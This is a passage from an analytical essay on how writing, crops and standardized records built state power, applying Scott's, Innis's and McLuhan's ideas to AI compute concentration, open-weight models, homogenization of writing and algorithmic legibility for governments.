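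Benati and colleagues looked most directly at the first states, following 32 polities in and around Mesopotamia at fifty-year intervals between about 3500 and 2900 BC. After a polity adopted writing, it tended to have more and larger government buildings and more signs of layered bureaucracy, but no more walls or weapons. Most of these effects disappeared once the researchers controlled for rule by religious elites. With 32 polities, it is hard to tell whether the temples used writing to build up the state or produced both the writing and the buildings.

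Crops may matter more than writing to the rise of states. Scott argued that grain suits a tax collector because it ripens above ground at a predictable time and stores well, whereas a farmer can leave cassava in the soil until the collector has gone. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2019) argued that reliance on taxable cereals, rather than greater food production, led to states. SciTechDaily reported that they separated the two explanations by using the exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World after 1492, which changed both how productive land was and how far cereals outperformed root crops.

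Opie and Atkinson also found that states emerged at a rate of 0.07 where people grew grain, and did not emerge where people grew none. But 14 of the 90 states with crop data depended mainly on something other than grain. Most of these were in tropical Africa, and there was no link between grain and states among the 241 societies of the Atlantic–Congo language family. *The Origins of States*, a blog essay, reports a rival study by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who found that the type of crop did not determine whether states formed, and that states formed faster on rich land that people could not easily leave.

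Writing seems to have come after the first towns and rulers but before most of the largest states. In Mesopotamia, temples were already collecting and storing grain, and tracking it with seals and tokens, when writing appeared at Uruk, by far the largest settlement of its time. Writing let rulers do more with the power they already had.

### Firms, landlords and public health

Some of Scott's critics objected that markets standardize too, which Scott had also said. In an interview quoted in Farrell's *Scott versus Hayek* (2010), he gave the example of Chicago's grain trade, which sorted an enormous variety of crops into two or three grades for shipping. *Markets and Metis* (2024) quotes his view that global capitalism is now perhaps the most powerful force for uniformity. He thought firms differ from states because their simplifications have to be profitable.

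Scott argued in a reply to his critics for Cato Unbound (2010) that coercion comes in degrees. This was his answer to the market defender's objection that nobody has to accept a firm's categories. At one end he put the Dutch in Batavia (now Jakarta), who sorted a mixed population into an official "Chinese" category with its own zone, courts and headmen. After about sixty years, people had taken on the identity. Language was his example of a standard that nobody can impose. He thought large firms were often closer to the Dutch than their defenders admit, because they can use their wealth to shape the law. A farmer who disliked Chicago's grades could sell elsewhere only if the railway went there.

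The economist Brad DeLong raised a different problem in *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010), that a state unable to see its people cannot protect them from local bullies. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were hiring his soldiers as private enforcers. One such landlord was Flavius Apion, whose tenant Anoup, legally a free man, begged him for mercy as his "wretched slave". Scott agreed that local custom can be oppressive. But DeLong's example is only partly about legibility. Justinian knew enough to describe the abuse and set a thirty-day deadline for returning the soldiers. His bigger difficulty, as DeLong notes, was that Apion had also headed the imperial bureaucracy.

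Standard records also do a lot of good. An ambulance can find Route 77 more easily than one of several Durham Roads. John Snow used the government's register of deaths to trace a London cholera outbreak to a water pump in 1854. The French Revolution replaced the old estates with a standard citizen who had equal rights, though the same change let Napoleon conscript soldiers on a new scale. Scott concluded that legibility is a capacity whose benefit or harm depends on how it is used.

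The people who create a record do not always decide how it is used. Dutch towns kept detailed population registers for ordinary administration that included each person's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the registers to find Jews. Scott observed that many peasant rebellions began by burning the local records office. In March 1943, members of the Dutch resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry, but most of the cards survived.

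## The three theories applied to AI

A large language model is a statistical model that learns patterns from an enormous body of text and writes new text in reply to requests. In *Harold Innis, Empire and AI*, Raymond Uzwyshyn (2026) applies Innis's scheme to such models. He argues that training takes in centuries of books, laws, letters and scientific papers, the sort of material that time-biased media preserve, and that the finished model answers anyone, anywhere, at once, as a space-biased medium would. Innis looked for a balance between media with opposite biases. Uzwyshyn thinks one kind of product now combines both biases, and that fewer than ten organizations control it. He calls the result a more comprehensive monopoly of knowledge than any Innis described.

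This follows only if a model is a medium in Innis's sense, a few firms control the supply, and no other medium is strong enough to offset it.

### Whether a model is a medium

Generative AI carries messages between people, as papyrus did, but it blends them so thoroughly that the reader can't tell who sent what. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, point out that when someone asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter, the help comes from thousands of earlier applicants and letter writers, even though none of them wrote the reply. This is a better reason to treat generative AI as a communication medium than the one the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) gives in *Generative AI as Digital Media*. Abiri groups it with search engines and social media because all three use algorithms and large stores of data to shape what people see,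 and because a few global companies run them.

That is enough to make a model a medium when people use it to find things out. The label fits less well when the model does the work itself. Companies now run models as agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and testing software with little supervision. A Roman emperor's letter achieved nothing until an official in the province acted on it, but an agent can both convey an instruction and carry it out. Innis's theory doesn't cover this case, which matters for central power because rulers have always depended on officials who might refuse, delay or misunderstand.

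Uzwyshyn's claim about time is weaker. Stone keeps the exact words for whoever comes to read them. A model keeps statistical patterns, and it can't reliably reproduce most of the documents it learned from. Commercial models are also short-lived. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed older models from ChatGPT and brought one of them, GPT-4o, back only after users protested. Uzwyshyn half concedes the point when he describes AI as "temporal extraction without temporal commitment". By Innis's definitions, a commercial chatbot is a space-biased medium that draws on time-biased ones. (A downloaded open-weight model is more durable, since it lasts as long as somebody keeps a copy.)

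The internet combined storage with reach before AI did. In *The Tyranny of Now*, a 2025 essay in the magazine The New Atlantis, Nicholas Carr applied Innis to the internet, search engines and social media, without mentioning AI. Carr wrote that the early internet promised to be both a worldwide network and a deep archive, with no centre for a government or company to seize. In his account, reach came to dominate because companies made their money from fresh material. Google's first search engine favoured pages that had earned links over time, but in 2010 the company rebuilt it to favour recent ones. Social networks gained central control through logins and sorting algorithms, even though the internet had no physical centre.

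If Carr is right, the owners' business determined which of the internet's two capacities prevailed, and the same could happen with AI. His complaint about present-mindedness is harder to apply to AI. A chatbot will answer a question about Byzantine taxes as readily as one about the day's news, and it needs a search tool to get the day's news at all.

### Who controls the supply

Uzwyshyn put the hardware for training a leading model at about $800 million and compared this barrier to the years an Egyptian scribe spent learning to write. The sums are now much larger. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You. That total covers more than training, but it gives an idea of how much a new competitor would have to raise.

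Ownership of the hardware is concentrated too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these companies for computing power. Most of the largest sites are in the United States. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counted only three Chinese sites among the top 60.

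The supply of AI computing power is concentrated, but "monopoly" overstates it for now, because the five owners compete for customers. Epoch AI also estimated that the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That could change within a few years. The developers' share is likely to grow, and Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railroad industry could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals.

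Uzwyshyn looks to libraries, archives and universities as an offset to AI, since they preserve sources, context and material that nobody has digitized. They are a poor match for Innis's main example, the Byzantine church, which had its own wealth and courts and whose support emperors needed. A library has nothing comparable, and it can only help people who choose to use it. Uzwyshyn reports that about 60% of Google searches now end without a click to an outside source. Farrell and colleagues look instead to rules and professions. Print eventually acquired editors, peer review and libel laws, and markets acquired deposit insurance and securities regulators, but only because people worked for a long time to establish them. An effective offset to AI probably requires the same kind of long effort.

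### Open-weight models and the margins

Innis expected new media to come from outside the old centres, and Uzwyshyn gives this role to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. His main example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and reportedly trained for only six million dollars. (That figure covered the final training run of the model underneath R1, and left out the research and the purchase of the hardware.)

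Open-weight models continue to challenge closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well as each leading open-weight model on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be wider.

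Other measures mostly show a longer delay. Epoch AI's general index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. The gap also shows little sign of closing. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out, R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Ergo was 175.

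"Margins" may be the wrong word for where these models come from. Amazon is one of the five companies that own most of the hardware. The Chinese developers are outside the American centre, but unlike the Phoenician traders, they work in a country that is itself a large power.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights.

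Even so, free weights do not necessarily disperse power, because they are useful only when run on suitable chips. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top of a general index, and the best on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Anyone who wants the strongest open model will therefore often have to rent computing power, quite possibly from one of the five large owners. Developers in the survey named the cost of computing more often than any other obstacle.

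The number of copies an organisation can run also matters, because agents can work in parallel. A company with a data centre can run many thousands of copies of a model, while a university with the same model file may manage a dozen. Training the next model takes even more hardware, as well as the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

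Open weights resemble the alphabet and chips resemble papyrus, although this is an inference from Innis's history that neither he nor Uzwyshyn made. People need chips to run open weights, just as they needed something to write on to use an easy script. The comparison has the same weakness as Innis's argument about papyrus, because concentrated supply does not necessarily mean central control. The large owners of chips rent computing power to almost anyone who pays. Embargoes can also fail. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

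In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi expect a less centralized economy if small, cheap models can do much of the work of big ones than if the big ones keep a decisive edge. Small models are already good enough for some purposes. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal, so no cloud company can cut off their access. But a small model is much less useful to someone whose opponent has a better one. In computer security, a defender who gets new models six months late can be exposed to attacks that only the newest models can find.

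### McLuhan and AI's pull towards sameness

McLuhan expected electric technology to replace mass production with variety. He described an automatic machine that could make eighty different kinds of car tailpipe in succession as cheaply as eighty identical ones. *Intention Is All You Need* (Sarkar, 2024) contrasts this forecast with studies in which AI made people's work more alike. In one, 293 people wrote short stories, and those who saw even a single AI-generated idea wrote stories closer to the average. In another, with 758 management consultants, most of those who had ChatGPT kept about 90% of its text, and their ideas varied less than those of consultants without it.

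These experiments used early chatbots on narrow tasks, and Farrell and colleagues think designers could counter the effect by having models with different perspectives debate each other. Also, no one is directing people to write similar stories. A study of 1,506 people, which Sarkar also cites, is more relevant to power. Participants wrote with help from a model that favoured one side of an argument, and a survey afterwards found that their opinions had shifted. If millions of people write with the same few models, the companies that adjust those models could shift opinion in many places at once, which is hard to reconcile with McLuhan's idea that centres are everywhere.

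### Reading people without standard categories

The officials Scott describes had to standardize names and roads before they could read a society. Machine learning may make this step unnecessary. Software can learn that the Guilford Road and the Durham Road are the same road, so nobody has to rename it.

Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, compared algorithms with Scott's bureaucracies. Both sort people into categories and act on the result. But an algorithm can work from messy data and throws away less of it. It can also place people in very narrow groups that change with their behavior. Netflix, for instance, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities".

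Legibility of this kind is harder to resist. American lenders once refused loans to neighbourhoods, many of them Black, and anyone could see the boundaries on a map and organize against them. Credit scores replaced the map with a number for each borrower. Some lenders' models now use signals as weak as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. A borrower may never learn that battery level counted, whereas a Filipino family in 1849 at least knew what surname the governor's officials had given it.

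Farrell and Shalizi find a precedent in Chicago's grain trade. The owners of grain elevators mixed good wheat with poor until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, and kept the gain. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how, because the grading looked like a technical matter. People harmed by a language model may find the harm even harder to explain, since the model's own designers often can't say what it has filtered out.

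Language models also let officials use records that were never standardized. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in 2025 that AI can bring together knowledge once too scattered for any centre to use. Farrell and Shalizi, who discuss their paper, give the example of paperwork in a Nebraska field office that becomes valuable when combined with statistics from Florida and national data held near Washington. Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy see a danger in this, because some freedoms depend on the state's inability to combine everything it already knows. The Dutch registers were dangerous in 1940 because they had a column for religion, but a government that can search letters, complaints and case notes by meaning could find people's religion without one.

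Governments have begun to use such tools. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent Hamas supporters whose visas it could cancel. The British government has a tool called Consult that sorts the public's written replies to official consultations. In 2025 it said that Consult had identified nearly the same themes as officials had in more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency gave language models various open-ended administrative tasks, often with very bad results, according to Farrell and Shalizi.

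### What the models miss

Farrell and Shalizi do not think machine reading ends the problem that Scott described. A model, like a census or a price, is a compressed summary, and every summary leaves something out. Developers train models to do well on average, accepting worse results in rare situations, and a model may give no sign that a situation is rare. A caseworker with a strange case can stop and ask what the rule is for, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has learned, sometimes with high confidence. The political scientist Daniel Berliner makes a related objection to automated reading of public comments, that the most useful comment often raises something nobody had thought of. Consult found the same main themes as officials did, but this doesn't answer his objection, because such tools find common themes most easily.

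Recent AI results in mathematics count against the broadest version of these doubts. Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* describes AI solutions to two big open problems in optimization, which OpenAI released in November 2026. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. These results were new, so models can handle some things absent from their training data. The results also fit poorly with Farrell and Shalizi's remark that models tend to become "hot messes" as they reason for longer.

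But mathematics suits AI unusually well. The problem contains everything needed to solve it, and a model can fail many times with little harm because a proof checker will reject the bad attempts. A benefits office has no such checker. If a widow's claim looks fraudulent because her late husband used two names, the fact that would clear her may not be in the file. Someone has to suspect that it exists and ask, which takes metis. A more capable model might well think to ask, provided the office lets it and somebody reads the answer. The remaining doubt is about missing facts and feedback more than novelty.

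### Whether better reading gives rulers more control

Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier argued in 2025 that AI able to match people at every kind of decision could replace officials and strengthen hierarchy, because leaders' orders would no longer lose their meaning as they were passed down. They accepted that citizens could lose some of their liberty as a result. Existing models may be able to do something similar. A model could explain how a general policy applies to the manufacture of ball bearings, for example, even if no senior official had considered the question. Farrell and Shalizi report that a senior Pentagon official wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defense strategy.

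Their main reply is that government consists largely of choices between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. In the 1930s, the Works Progress Administration had to weigh stimulating the American economy against getting help to the unemployed quickly. No algorithm can calculate the right mix, and officials at every level keep adjusting it as they learn what works. This is a good argument that AI will not govern well by itself, but it is less convincing against centralization, because a ruler who chose the mix and had a million agents apply it would hold more power than before, even if the choice was bad.

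The other reply is that rulers will be misinformed. Chinese leaders have long rewarded provincial officials for growth, and the officials have responded by inflating their figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if the leaders turn to AI-written assessments, their subordinates will doctor the documents the AI reads. They also cite Yang's argument that repressive states are especially short of data, because people who are afraid to protest leave little evidence from which a model could learn to predict protests.

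Bullock and his co-authors acknowledge that people outside government may also use AI to obscure the data the state collects, and open-weight models let them do so without a company's permission. But citizens are still at a disadvantage. A taxpayer with a good model can write a better appeal, while the tax office can compare millions of returns and compel people to hand over their records.

Farrell and Shalizi tentatively predict that officials with language models will be harder to control than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear. They may be right about the officials, but a ruler can be badly misinformed and still have enormous power over ordinary people, as in their own example from Maoist China. Provincial statistics greatly exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities believed them and took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved to death.
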